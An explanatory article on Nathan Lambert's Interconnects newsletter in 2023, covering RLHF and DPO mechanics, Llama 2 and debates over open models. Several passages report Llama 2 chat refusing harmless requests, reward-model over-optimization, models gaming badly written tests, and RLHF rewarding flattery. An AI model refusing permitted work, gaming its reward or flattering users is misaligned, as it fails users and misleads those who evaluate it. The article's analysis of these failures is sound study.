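# Nathan Lambert's Interconnects newsletter in 2023

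## The newsletter in 2023 and its change of name

Interconnects is a newsletter on artificial intelligence that the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert publishes on Substack. It was called Democratizing Automation until April 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and for the next year Lambert wrote about once a week on what followed: how companies train chat models on people's preferences, which models outsiders can download, and how safe models are, whether or not they can be downloaded. He also worked on these problems professionally, which influenced the posts.

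A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage fluently but will not reliably answer a question or follow an instruction. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training the same weights further on a smaller, chosen set of data. One method of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts the weights to make outputs that people prefer more likely.

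Developers then choose who gets the weights. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) defined open weights as trained weights released for anyone to download and run. Claude and GPT are available only through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the company's computers and receive text back. An API customer never holds the model, and the company can alter, reprice or withdraw it. People who download the weights must supply their own computers, but they can keep their copy, study it and fine-tune it for purposes the developer did not anticipate. In 2023, people disagreed about whether such a model should be called "open".

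### Lambert's career and interests

Lambert came to language models from robotics. In *Farewell Ai2*, a 2026 Interconnects post, he recalled arriving at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2017 to study microscopic machines and deciding at once that he should be working on AI. Two of Berkeley's AI professors, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, declined to advise him, and he got into the field through one of Levine's postdoctoral researchers. His doctorate, which he finished in 2022, combined machine learning and robotics, according to *Nathan Lambert*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. Much of it concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. He also interned at DeepMind and at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, as the hosts of the podcast Latent Space noted in *RLHF 201*, their interview with him.

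In May 2022 Lambert joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for download. By his own account he wasted his time there until ChatGPT came out. Then he used his background in reinforcement learning to write an explanation of RLHF. It went viral, and Hugging Face had him form an RLHF team, which he led while still learning about language models. In the summer of 2023 he gave a tutorial on RLHF at a machine-learning conference in Hawaii, where he met Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and heard that Ai2 was hiring. He started there in October.

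Both employers gave Lambert a professional interest in the success of models that anyone can download. Hugging Face's business relies on people sharing models and data, and Ai2 was preparing to release its own open model, Olmo. Lambert was candid about this interest. In December 2022, in Interconnects' *Closed-API vs Open-source continues*, he wrote that Hugging Face would gain nothing from the boom in RLHF unless it found a way to get the necessary data, and he conceded that his gloomy analysis was "negative on the things I am working on myself". His professional interest is no reason to discount posts like this, in which he argued against his own side, but it matters more for those in which he defended openness. He had other reasons for defending it too. In 2026 he named the concentration of power as one of the risks that had made him want a strong open ecosystem, and he dated that motive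 to three or four years earlier.

### Democratizing Automation

The older newsletter dated from 2020 and had a different focus. Interconnects' *Sitemap* lists titles from that year such as "Towards an Ethics for Roboticists", "The uncanny world of robots at home" and "Recommendations are a game - a dangerous game (for us)". From the perspective of reinforcement learning, robots and recommendation systems are similar because both act on the world and then have to respond to the results.

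Lambert approached ChatGPT from that perspective. In Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, also from December 2022, he proposed looking at all machine-learning systems in terms of feedback, and he sorted human feedback by how direct it is. Paid annotators can judge a model's outputs, as they do in RLHF. Ordinary users give feedback just by using a service. Most indirectly, a system can change how its users behave, much as a billboard affects what a driver buys two weeks later, and those changes become new data for the system. He thought the less direct feedback was lower in quality but more plentiful. His examples were BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot meant to improve from conversations with the public, and a paper from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, on a recommendation system that keeps training while people use it.

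ChatGPT mattered to this argument because Lambert saw it as the first mainstream success for reinforcement learning since AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. He was unsure how much credit the method deserved, since the published results might owe more to good data from human annotators than to the reinforcement learning that used it. For the moment he leaned towards the data, but he hoped he was wrong because the learning process interested him more. Near the end he mentioned that he might start working on RLHF.

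In the closed-API post, Lambert turned to the business of selling access to models. Earlier in 2022 the image generator Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, had taken so much use away from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 that OpenAI cut its prices, and many people thought selling access through an API was no longer a viable business. ChatGPT reversed that view, and Lambert attributed the reversal to data. Stable Diffusion could be trained on LAION, a public collection of images, but RLHF needs judgments from people, and companies were paying one supplier, Surge AI, between $100,000 and $1 million for a dataset on a specific task. Few buyers would give away something that expensive. Meanwhile, OpenAI was collecting new data from more than a million users. Even so, Lambert expected that an open-source ChatGPT would "surely" appear within six months.

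### The new name

Lambert announced the change in Interconnects' *The next chapter*. He told readers to expect no regular issue that week, which puts the announcement in the week of 19 April 2023, between the Wednesday issues of 12 and 26 April. His reasons were that the old name was poor branding and did not describe what he was building. He thought he was good at linking ideas, writing about the interface between AI systems and society, and working on the border between technical and general explanation.

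In computing, an interconnect is a device that passes information from one computer to another. Training a large model takes many GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, because the model or its data will not fit on a single machine. Engineers split the weights or the data among the chips, which have to exchange results as they go. If the links between them are slow, expensive chips sit idle. This did not matter when researchers trained small models on one rented GPU. Lambert reported that by the spring of 2023 the links had often become the bottleneck, and that half the engineers at startups with large clusters would complain about them over a beer. Some could not train large models at all on the machines they rented from a given provider under contracts worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

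He then compared the subfields of AI to those single GPUs. They had once been able to work alone, but now they had to exchange what they knew, "especially when they disagree". His favourite example came from his own experience. Specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle text, had built the most capable action-taking models, but the people who understood how such systems behave and surprise their makers worked in reinforcement learning. A few years earlier, many researchers would have dismissed a link between the two fields as "interdisciplinary research". He also wanted people outside AI to learn the details so that they could have a say in how companies build the technology.

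Meta's Llama 2 paper, published that July, was good evidence of the gap he described. It said that reinforcement learning had seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to people in NLP but had proved highly effective. Lambert quoted the passage to Latent Space as a sign that sceptics were changing their minds.

The newsletter changed its subject before it changed its name. Three of the first four 2023 posts listed in Interconnects' *Sitemap* have titles about robots or reinforcement learning in general. From February onwards, the main subjects are RLHF, GPT-4 and the politics of AI. Robotics came back only occasionally, in posts on Tesla's Autopilot, Cruise's driverless cars, and whether robots could take off as text generators had.

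### The year in figures

At the end of December, Lambert counted 55 posts and one interview published by Interconnects in 2023. Five of the posts were for paying subscribers only. The number of subscribers had grown more than tenfold to over 8,000, and in a few months the site had more than 100,000 views. He called 2023 the first year of Interconnects, although eleven of the posts had gone out under the old name. He counted the posts by theme as follows.

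| Theme | Posts | An example |
|---|---|---|
| What RLHF does and how to understand it | 8 | "How RLHF actually works" |
| Progress of open language models | 7 | "Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap" |
| Techniques for language models | 6 | "The Q* hypothesis" |
| Model releases | 5 | "Llama 2: an incredible open LLM" |
| Moats (lasting advantages over competitors) | 3 | "Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats" |
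| State of the industry | 3 | "Behind the curtain" |
| Reward and preference models | 2 | "Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models" |

The count is approximate, since one of the three posts on moats dates from December 2022. Roughly twenty posts fall outside the themes, including pieces on disinformation and self-driving cars and a few notices, such as the one about the name change.

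### "Behind the curtain"

*Behind the curtain* (2023), which tops Lambert's list of the year's most-viewed posts, has hardly any technical content. Published on 5 April, two weeks before the newsletter changed its name, it describes what the months since ChatGPT had been like for the people he knew in AI. He wrote that everyone seemed "extremely motivated and extremely close to burning out". Established professors were ready to leave for companies or start their own, and graduate students were competing with venture-backed firms.

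Lambert described how the hurry made research less careful and harder to plan. That spring, several groups fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model to follow instructions and released the results as Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and Baize. All except Alpaca, which had the advantage of being first, got attention on Twitter for a few days before people stopped discussing them. The teams gave up careful evaluation to be quick, and Lambert thought conference reviewers should mostly ignore their claims until the documentation improved. Researchers had once been able to see roughly what was coming by reading papers, but much of the progress now arrived as products and releases, any of which could make a team's project pointless overnight.

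Lambert was rather uncomfortable about AI safety. He had only just come to see it as a real problem, and it was already a public one. He reasoned that if safety mattered and language models were here to stay, nobody had a good reason to race, and he blamed the race entirely on commercial incentives. He chose to keep working and to discuss the social questions openly, while allowing that safety concerns "could easily trump my desire for technical progress". He advised colleagues to care more about the process of research than the outcome, to ask managers for a plan that the next big release would not overturn, and, when somebody else published first, to forget it quickly and carry on.

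Lambert based this account on people he knew and offered no survey or figures. His later career fits it, though. In his 2026 farewell post, he attributed much of his rise to senior scientists disappearing into closed companies as public interest surged, which left room for a few younger people who still published.

Lambert told Latent Space that so many people read the post because he had written down "the thing that everyone in AI was feeling", and that his timely pieces and opinion pieces always did best. The post also drew a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. It was among the year's most popular even though the ranking by total views favoured later posts, as the audience was many times larger by the autumn. An essay on his job search, published on 11 October, was also among the most popular.

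### How Lambert wrote, and how far to trust the posts

Lambert wrote to learn. In the December review he described keeping a live journal on the blog of his progress in understanding RLHF. A post on a subject he knew could take three hours and one on a new subject more than ten, and he wrote some of them on his phone on the train. He did very little outlining or editing and relied on readers to report mistakes. "Behind the curtain" ends with thanks to the AI ethics researcher Meg Mitchell for a typo fix. Other mistakes remain uncorrected. The December review places some of the progress of 2023 in "the second half of 2024", and "Behind the curtain" still contains a prediction that people would talk of an "AI Bill of Rights", although a reader pointed out in the comments that the White House had already issued one. When a subject needed more than a small correction, he wrote another post, as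 he did within weeks of his first posts on Llama 2 and on LLM agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks.

These habits make the posts good evidence of what a well-placed researcher believed in a given week, but weaker evidence of the facts at the time, particularly inside closed companies. Lambert described the closed-API post as "a rumor collection", and it includes a rumour that ChatGPT had only about six billion weights. In one of the year's most popular posts, he used published papers to guess what Q*, a reported OpenAI project, was. Soon afterwards he told Latent Space that OpenAI had probably just seen a moderate gain on some benchmark. A year after predicting an open-source ChatGPT within six months, he wrote that the race to reproduce it had been derailed and that most builders no longer aimed directly at matching it. Any claim taken from the newsletter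 should therefore be dated, since his opinion may have changed within months.

### Lambert and the newsletter in 2026

The newsletter has grown about tenfold again since 2023. Lambert reported 70,000 subscribers, about 900 of them paying, in Interconnects' *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026), and the Interconnects front page later listed over 80,000. He has written more than 300 posts since he began publishing weekly. His style is still unpolished. He never set out to write that way, but he now does so by choice because he expects a raw and personal voice to do well as machine-written text spreads.

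Lambert left Ai2 in 2026, after leading the fine-tuning of its Olmo models. By November he was speaking as executive director of Trillium Labs, in a Cornell talk titled *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026). *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) describes Trillium as his new non-profit for post-training, the current name for everything developers do to a base model to make it useful, including RLHF. He discloses on the Interconnects "About" page that since June 2026 he has been a paid adviser to Arcee AI, which builds open-weight models, and to Mercor, which he considers an ally in making evaluation and post-training more open.

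## What reinforcement learning from human feedback does to a model

Lambert explained his view of RLHF most fully in *How RLHF actually works*, published on 21 June 2023, after he had worked on the subject full-time for six to eight months. Readers kept asking him why the method works, and until the week before publication, he had answered that nobody knew.

### The three stages

RLHF starts from a capable model that can already follow instructions. Developers usually make one by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a base model to imitate good answers to a set of prompts. Lambert thought many open projects went wrong at this stage. Some trained on text copied from proprietary chatbots, and others on datasets that nobody had inspected properly. Both sources contain evasive answers with phrases like "as a language model", and a model that learns to imitate them is less helpful even before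 RLHF begins.

The second stage begins with preference data. Developers sample two answers to each prompt and pay someone to choose the better one. In *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) told Stanford students that developers collect comparisons because training on absolute scores did not work and training on pairs did. He labelled a batch himself every few months and found the latest one very hard, because both answers ran to several coherent paragraphs and the choice usually came down to style. Refusals are easier because they don't require an annotator. For a prompt that the model should not answer, a developer can pair the model's answer with a stock refusal and mark the refusal as preferred.

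Developers then train a reward model on these labels. It is typically a copy of the language model with a different final layer, which outputs a single score instead of predicting the next word. Lambert described the training only in words, but Meta's researchers printed the standard loss, the quantity that training reduces, in *Llama 2* (2023):

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r is the score of an answer, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which converts any number z into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer at 1.2 and the rejected one at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the reward model assigns a 69% probability to the annotator's choice. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding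 ten to both doesn't change it, and the data don't determine what a score of 1.2 means by itself.

In the third stage, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm in 2023 was proximal policy optimization (PPO). Since a reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data, developers also subtract a penalty for drifting:

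reward = score − β × KL(current model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. Lambert was more concerned with coverage. The reward model must have been trained on every kind of text that the chat model will produce, and the training prompts should cover the same range and no more. He guessed this was why so few groups had released models trained with RLHF.

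### The June thesis

Lambert had narrowed his view of RLHF to "a style transfer", with a topic filter and some "gentle bug squashing". The topic filter comes from the stock refusals. The bugs include odd formatting, repeated phrases and ignoring the last message in a conversation. He also said that RLHF does not make subtle corrections of fact or add base capabilities, such as knowing a subject or how to code.

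Lambert's main argument was that annotators notice problems of presentation more readily than factual errors. Somebody comparing two long answers will spot a repeated paragraph at once, but will probably judge by instinct whether a date is right, because developers ask for fact-checking on only part of the data, if any. The labels therefore contain a lot of information about presentation but little about truth, and a reward model can learn only what is in the labels. OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with the annotators 60–70% of the time, and Lambert thought the annotators probably agreed with each other no more often than that.

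Published results also supported him. RLHF had historically made little difference to scores on standard benchmarks. InstructGPT made up more facts after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. With WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, reinforcement learning compared poorly with generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

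This evidence supports the claim about style better than the claim about capabilities. A few early models showed no benchmark gain, but that does not show that preference training cannot produce one. Lambert thought those two systems were poor showcases for it because open-ended conversation depends more on preferences. He also said that a couple of people at the leading companies had told him his account was accurate, but nobody else could verify this.

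### Llama 2 as a test

Four weeks later, Meta documented the whole process in its Llama 2 paper. Lambert had early access to the paper and published his analysis, *Llama 2*, in Interconnects on release day, 18 July.

For supervised fine-tuning, Meta set aside millions of examples from outside sources and used 27,540 that its own contractors had written. When the researchers compared 180 of these with the resulting model's outputs, the model often did as well as the people, so they moved their annotation budget to preferences. They collected 1,418,091 comparisons. They also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because a single model struggles when the most helpful answer is an unsafe one. Lambert summarised the accuracy of these models as 65–70%, and across all the test sets the averages were 70.6% for helpfulness and 64.3% for safety. On Meta's own data, accuracy depended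 heavily on how strongly the annotator preferred one answer:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model, helpfulness test | Safety model, safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

When two answers were close in quality, the reward models did little better than the 50% expected from random guessing. They could still rank a clearly better answer higher, which matters more for training.

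Meta then ran five rounds of RLHF. Annotators judged new answers every week, and the researchers retrained the reward models to keep up with the changing chat model. In the early rounds, the researchers used only rejection sampling: generating many answers to a prompt, keeping the one with the highest score and fine-tuning on it. They added PPO at the end. The third version got worse at rhyming until the researchers mixed the best answers from earlier rounds back in. In the final human evaluation, raters preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and called 31.5% a tie.

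Meta's researchers claimed more for RLHF than Lambert had in June. They argued that a model that imitates written answers can write no better than its best annotators and also picks up the faults of the worst. Preference training can go further because people can judge writing that they could not have produced. Lambert called theirs the first paper to say that RLHF "fundamentally improves the ceiling of the model". Other groups had been playing it down as a tool for style or safety, and Lambert did not mention that he had done much the same in June.

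The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different limits. Meta's limit is the skill of the annotators, and a model can exceed that without exceeding Lambert's limit, which is what the base model already contains. Lambert wrote in his release-day post that everything else relies on the base model and that RLHF makes its knowledge available. Meta's argument still weakens the description of RLHF as style transfer, because if RLHF makes a model write better than the people who trained it, most people would call that a gain in capability.

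Meta had little direct evidence for the claim, which its researchers only "posit", and their human evaluation included no coding or reasoning prompts. The largest chat model scored 64 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, compared with 50 for its base model. This seems to conflict with Lambert's view that RLHF does little for truthfulness, but some or all of the gain may have come from the supervised stage before RLHF.

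Lambert also estimated what Meta had paid for the preference data, assuming roughly market prices. His post first gave about $20 million in the body and $25 million in the summary. The next day he added a note that he had been off by a factor of two because he had counted prompts instead of comparisons. In *Llama 2 follow-up*, later that week, he put the cost at about $8 million and explained that each prompt leads to about four turns of conversation. The new figure, about $5.60 per comparison, is also rough, since dividing $20 million by two or by four does not give exactly $8 million. He corrected the body of the original post, but the summary still gives $25 million.

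### Why the chat model refused innocent requests

Users soon found that the Llama 2 chat model refused harmless requests, such as how to make spicy mayonnaise or how to kill a process (stop a running program). Lambert found this very annoying, and in the follow-up he blamed too much RLHF. During training, developers mostly watch the reward model's score, which keeps rising. But the reward model is right only 65–75% of the time, so after too many steps the chat model overdoes whatever scores highly, even where a broader evaluation would show it getting worse. His own team was trying to catch this by running other benchmarks after every pass through the training data.

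As evidence he cited Meta's finding that the model refused up to 27% of borderline prompts. These were 210 harmless requests written to look dangerous, such as one for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet. However, Meta's experiment varied the amount of safety data, not the length of training. Refusals rose from 15% to 27% as Meta added more safety data. On ordinary prompts the rate never went above about 0.05%.

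Meta's results support the part of Lambert's explanation that concerns the reward model. One test question asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The model trained without safety data described a dish, though the wrong one. The model trained with all the safety data warned against sexual activity with a pan. The safety reward model scored the first answer 0.53 and the second 0.92, so it was rewarding the mistake. Meta reported no refusal rates by training length, so it is unknown whether more training steps made the problem worse. Its PPO runs lasted only 200 to 400 iterations, and the researchers used separate prompts to decide when to stop. Lambert also wondered whether the instructions placed before each conversation were partly responsible.

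### The case against RLHF

This problem is a form of over-optimization. In *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, from August, Lambert reported on a conference talk by OpenAI's John Schulman, who defined over-optimization as optimizing a proxy objective so far that the true objective first improves and then gets worse. In RLHF, the proxy is the reward model's score, and the true objective is what is good for the user, which nobody can write down.

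In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues made the strongest case that better engineering would not fix this. The 32 researchers surveyed problems with the feedback, the reward model and the training that follows, and classified each as tractable or fundamental. They called a problem fundamental if developers could overcome it only with a method that is no longer RLHF.

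They mainly argued that annotators record what they approve of, which is not always what is good. In one study they cited, people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. Training on such judgments rewards a model for sounding confident and for flattering people. The researchers also argued that one reward model cannot represent people who disagree. Published agreement rates between annotators, or between annotators and researchers, ran from 63% to 77%. Developers treat the disagreement as noise, so the reward model reflects the majority's preferences.

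Comparisons can mislead even with only one annotator. Suppose an annotator always rates type A answers 1. Type B answers are worth 10, but the annotator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates them 0. A wins 60% of comparisons, although B's average rating is 4. Casper and colleagues concluded that developers should treat RLHF as one safety measure among several whose failures do not coincide.

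Lambert welcomed the survey and expected it to occupy graduate students for years. He objected that many of the labels seemed the wrong way round, and that the problems came from the current technical set-up more than from RLHF in general. He did not say which labels he would change, so his objection is hard to assess. It also does not seem to answer the argument about approval. Better tools would help annotators miss fewer errors, but a model trained on approval would still benefit from winning approval in other ways. Flattery was still a problem in May 2025, when Interconnects published a post, listed under *RLHF*, on sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

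Lambert's research that autumn was closer to the critics' view than his reply suggests. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) pointed out that developers train a reward model on preferences, optimize a language model against its scores, and then evaluate the result on benchmarks of knowledge or arithmetic. RLHF relies on the assumption that success at each step carries over to the next.

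### Does RLHF need reinforcement learning?

In May 2023 Rafailov (2023) and colleagues at Stanford had published *Direct Preference Optimization*, which offered a way to skip much of this machinery. They started from the fact that the third stage of RLHF has a known mathematical solution. The model that best trades a high score against drift gives each answer this probability:

π(answer) = π_ref(answer) × e^(r/β) / Z

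Here π_ref is the starting model, r is the answer's score, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can be solved for r, and the reward-model loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z cancels out. What remains is the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

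This is the earlier loss with a new kind of score. An answer now scores highly if the model is more likely to write it than the starting model was. To reach the earlier loss of 0.37 with β at 0.1, the model has to raise the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's by a factor of about 3,000. That change is spread over hundreds of words, so the average change per word is small.

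DPO removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the need to generate new answers during training. It still needs preference data and a copy of the starting model. Lambert estimated that adding the loss to existing software took four to six lines of code.

In June he was excited about DPO, but by August he had doubts. He accepted the mathematics but was not convinced that the method would scale to general-purpose chat. He asked whether optimizing the score more directly might do harm if the score is only a proxy. He had also heard rumours that the DPO paper compared its method with a weak version of PPO. He valued having a separate reward model, which researchers could examine and run many experiments against, whereas DPO produces only a finished model.

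By November, a small model called Zephyr had drawn a lot of attention with DPO, and Lambert's new team at Ai2 had copied its settings to train Tülu 2, which had 70 billion weights. According to Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, the first run worked, which had never happened to Lambert before. The crucial setting was the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Both teams used one about 600 times smaller than a common default.

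Lambert pointed out that GPT-4 had both rated the answers in the preference data and judged the finished models, so part of the gain may have come from matching GPT-4's preferences. DPO also sharply lowered both models' scores on a multilingual question-answering test.

In December, Lambert concluded in his post *Do we need RL for RLHF?* that nobody knew yet. The developers of another small model, Starling, had seen no significant gain from DPO, but their starting model had already been through similar training. Nvidia had found a slight edge for PPO, but with a DPO learning rate that Lambert considered high. He thought that data, tools and evaluation were holding open projects back more than the choice of algorithm, and that clear answers would take at least another six months. He also left open whether DPO could use rewards that come from a program, such as whether code runs correctly.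 If it could not, researchers would always need a method based on reinforcement learning.

### How Lambert has revised the thesis

DPO was a success in open research. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert credited Zephyr, Tülu 2 and other models from that autumn with starting a surge of research on post-training. But the most important later change came from reinforcement learning.

In August 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy dismissed the reward model as "just a vibe check", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. He argued that developers cannot run RLHF for long before the model learns to game the score, and that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model at scale in an open domain. Within months developers had found a way round the first problem by using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR),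 in which the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems or code that must pass tests. The result of the check replaces the reward model's score, so developers can train for much longer, although a model can still exploit a badly written test. By February 2025 Lambert called the new style of training "a far bigger deal than the emergence of RLHF". He had hoped for something like it in the June 2023 post, where he proposed rewarding chatbots for completing tasks.

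Lambert's account of RLHF itself has changed less. *Introduction*, the page for the first chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF on the website of its publisher, Manning, says that RLHF mainly changes the style, tone and format of answers, which is close to the June thesis. But it rejects the phrase "just style transfer", because RLHF also improves benchmark scores, and it warns that too much optimization can harm other abilities. The August 2026 edition, Lambert (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has an appendix called "Beyond 'Just Style'" and a section on over-refusal and "too much RLHF".

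Lambert has now replaced the claim that RLHF adds no base capabilities with what he calls the elicitation theory. In this theory, a base model contains latent abilities, and post-training draws them out and develops them into useful behaviour. The theory fits the benchmark gains, which the June thesis did not predict. It is also harder to refute, since anyone can call an ability latent once training has brought it out.

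Developers now combine supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, Lambert reserved preference training for questions with no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. He has remained interested in that side of the work, and in November 2025 he published research on character training, which shapes a model's personality.

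## What counts as an open model, and what closed labs disclose

In February 2023, in Interconnects' *The RLHF battle lines are drawn*, Lambert estimated that open developers were starting about a year and a half behind the closed companies. He compared two of Meta's open language models with their closed counterparts, matching OPT (May 2022) with OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020) and LLaMA (February 2023) with DeepMind's Chinchilla (March 2022). The lags were 23 and 11 months, an average of 17. Lambert admitted that both comparisons were "a little stretched", and two pairs are too few to show a trend. He thought open developers were probably still losing ground, though more slowly than before. Closed companies employed most of the engineers who could run very large training jobs, and the joke on Twitter was that there were 200 of them in the world.

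The gap is now much smaller. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average difference was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in hacking and other cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives it as six to seven months in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI safety institute estimated four to seven months.

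The lag behind closed models also varies by country. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, measures it by the age of the closed model that a new open one has just overtaken. By that measure, Chinese open models have been four to six months behind. American ones were eight to nine months behind until Amazon's Ergo cut their lag to six in December. Even nine months is half of his 2023 estimate, although he based that estimate on release dates, not benchmark scores. In 2023 he expected open models to come from groups such as OpenAssistant and EleutherAI, and he did not mention the Chinese companies that now lead.

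### Degrees of openness

In these measurements, a model counts as open if people can download it. Whether that is enough became a matter of public debate in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 and called it open source. Lambert's Interconnects post *If it's not fully closed ML, it's open* started from a scale by Irene Solaiman, his colleague at Hugging Face.

| Level | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
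| Fully closed | No access |
| Gradual or staged access | Access that widens over time |
| Hosted access | Use of the model on the developer's own site |
| Cloud-based or API access | Use of the model from their own software |
| Downloadable access | The weights |
| Fully open | The weights and everything else needed to rebuild the model |

Llama 2 and its predecessor belong at the downloadable level. Solaiman also grouped the parts of a release by whether people use them to access the model, analyse its risks or replicate it. These groups overlap; for example, researchers need the training data to replicate a model, but also to check that data for copyrighted text or social bias.

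Lambert liked this scheme because it separates replication from safety, which people often conflate when they argue for openness. Meta, for example, had published safety evaluations of Llama 2, so it had at least attempted risk analysis, but nobody outside the company could replicate the model.

### Llama 2 and the meaning of "open source"

In software, open source means roughly that anyone can see, change and distribute the code. Two clauses in Meta's Llama 2 licence kept the model from meeting that definition. One required companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the model's release to ask Meta for a separate licence before using it commercially. Since the clause counted users only at that date, a startup that later passed the limit would not need one. Lambert thought Meta was aiming at existing competitors, perhaps Snap and Telegram, which had both passed 700 million that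 year.

The other clause forbade people to use Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. OpenAI had a similar rule. Lambert found it laughable that companies trained on anything they could reach on the internet and then told others not to train on their models. He also pointed out that there was no agreed definition of a large language model, and he expected courts to throw out such clauses.

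He considered the missing training data a greater failing than the licence. Meta described the data only as publicly available, and Lambert's follow-up post gave one possible reason, which was that Meta was already being sued over the data for the first LLaMA. His main concern was that developers who built on Llama depended on Meta to keep releasing new versions, whereas other people can take over the code of an abandoned open-source program. Epoch's data lend this concern some support, since Meta offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through an API. By then, however, developers could turn to Chinese models. Publishing the data would not have removed the dependence, because few groups could afford to repeat the training, and Lambert himself expected full replication by the public to be extremely rare.

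The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejected Meta's "open source" label in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*. Under OSI's definition, a licence may not discriminate against people, groups or fields of activity. Meta's user limit breaks this rule, and so does its acceptable-use policy, which bans some purposes. OSI did not object to Meta's wish to hold back competitors, only to its calling the licence open source. It defended the rule against restricting fields of activity by arguing that nobody can foresee where a technology will be useful. The Linux kernel, for example, now runs in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets. Meta's policy ruled out work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure, some of which might be very beneficial. OSI thought even a requirement to obey the law was a problem, because laws conflict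 between countries and some are unjust.

Alessio Fanelli, a co-host of Latent Space, agreed that Llama 2 was not open source but thought the distinction mattered little. Lambert quoted him recalling that the database company MongoDB had adopted a licence to stop Amazon from selling MongoDB's software as a hosted service. OSI does not recognise that licence, yet most developers still call MongoDB open source. Fanelli concluded that the term was coming to mean little more than "source available". He may be right about how people use the term, but that does not answer OSI's point about what users are free to do. Llama 2 may not meet even this looser standard, because its weights were available but its training data were not.

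Unlike Fanelli, Lambert thought the distinction mattered. He had put "open-source" in the headline of his release-day post, but withdrew the term within days as technically incorrect. He saw no contradiction in still calling the release "the biggest moment of the year in open-source AI", because a model can help open developers enormously without meeting their definition. He admitted that people on his side had been bending their values to help the movement, for example by announcing an "open-source ChatGPT" with each new fine-tuned LLaMA, and he graded his own record at about a B.

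His preferred definition is less convincing. He wanted to call a model open-source if anyone could get its weights and use them without restriction. A developer could meet that standard while keeping all its data secret, which was his biggest complaint about Meta. He and most others now use the term "open-weight", which avoids this problem because it refers only to the weights.

OSI was already collecting proposals for a definition of open-source AI, and it published version 1.0 in October 2024. The definition requires developers to release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They do not have to release the data itself. Critics replied that nobody can properly study or rebuild a model without its data.

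Ai2's Olmo goes further than OSI requires. When the first version came out in February 2024, Willison noted that Ai2 had published the entire training dataset along with the model and code. He thought Olmo might be the best model yet with fully documented training data. Fully open models have remained relatively small. The largest Olmo at the end of 2025 had 32 billion weights, compared with about a trillion for Ergo.

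The argument about licences has also returned. Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host on the December podcast, recalled that developers switched to open licences after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Many developers now want a share of their users' revenue. Amazon released Ergo on such terms and added an acceptable-use policy, so OSI's objections to Llama 2 apply to it almost unchanged. Brand doubted that the income would be worth the legal trouble to a company as rich as Amazon.

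### Do closed companies have a moat?

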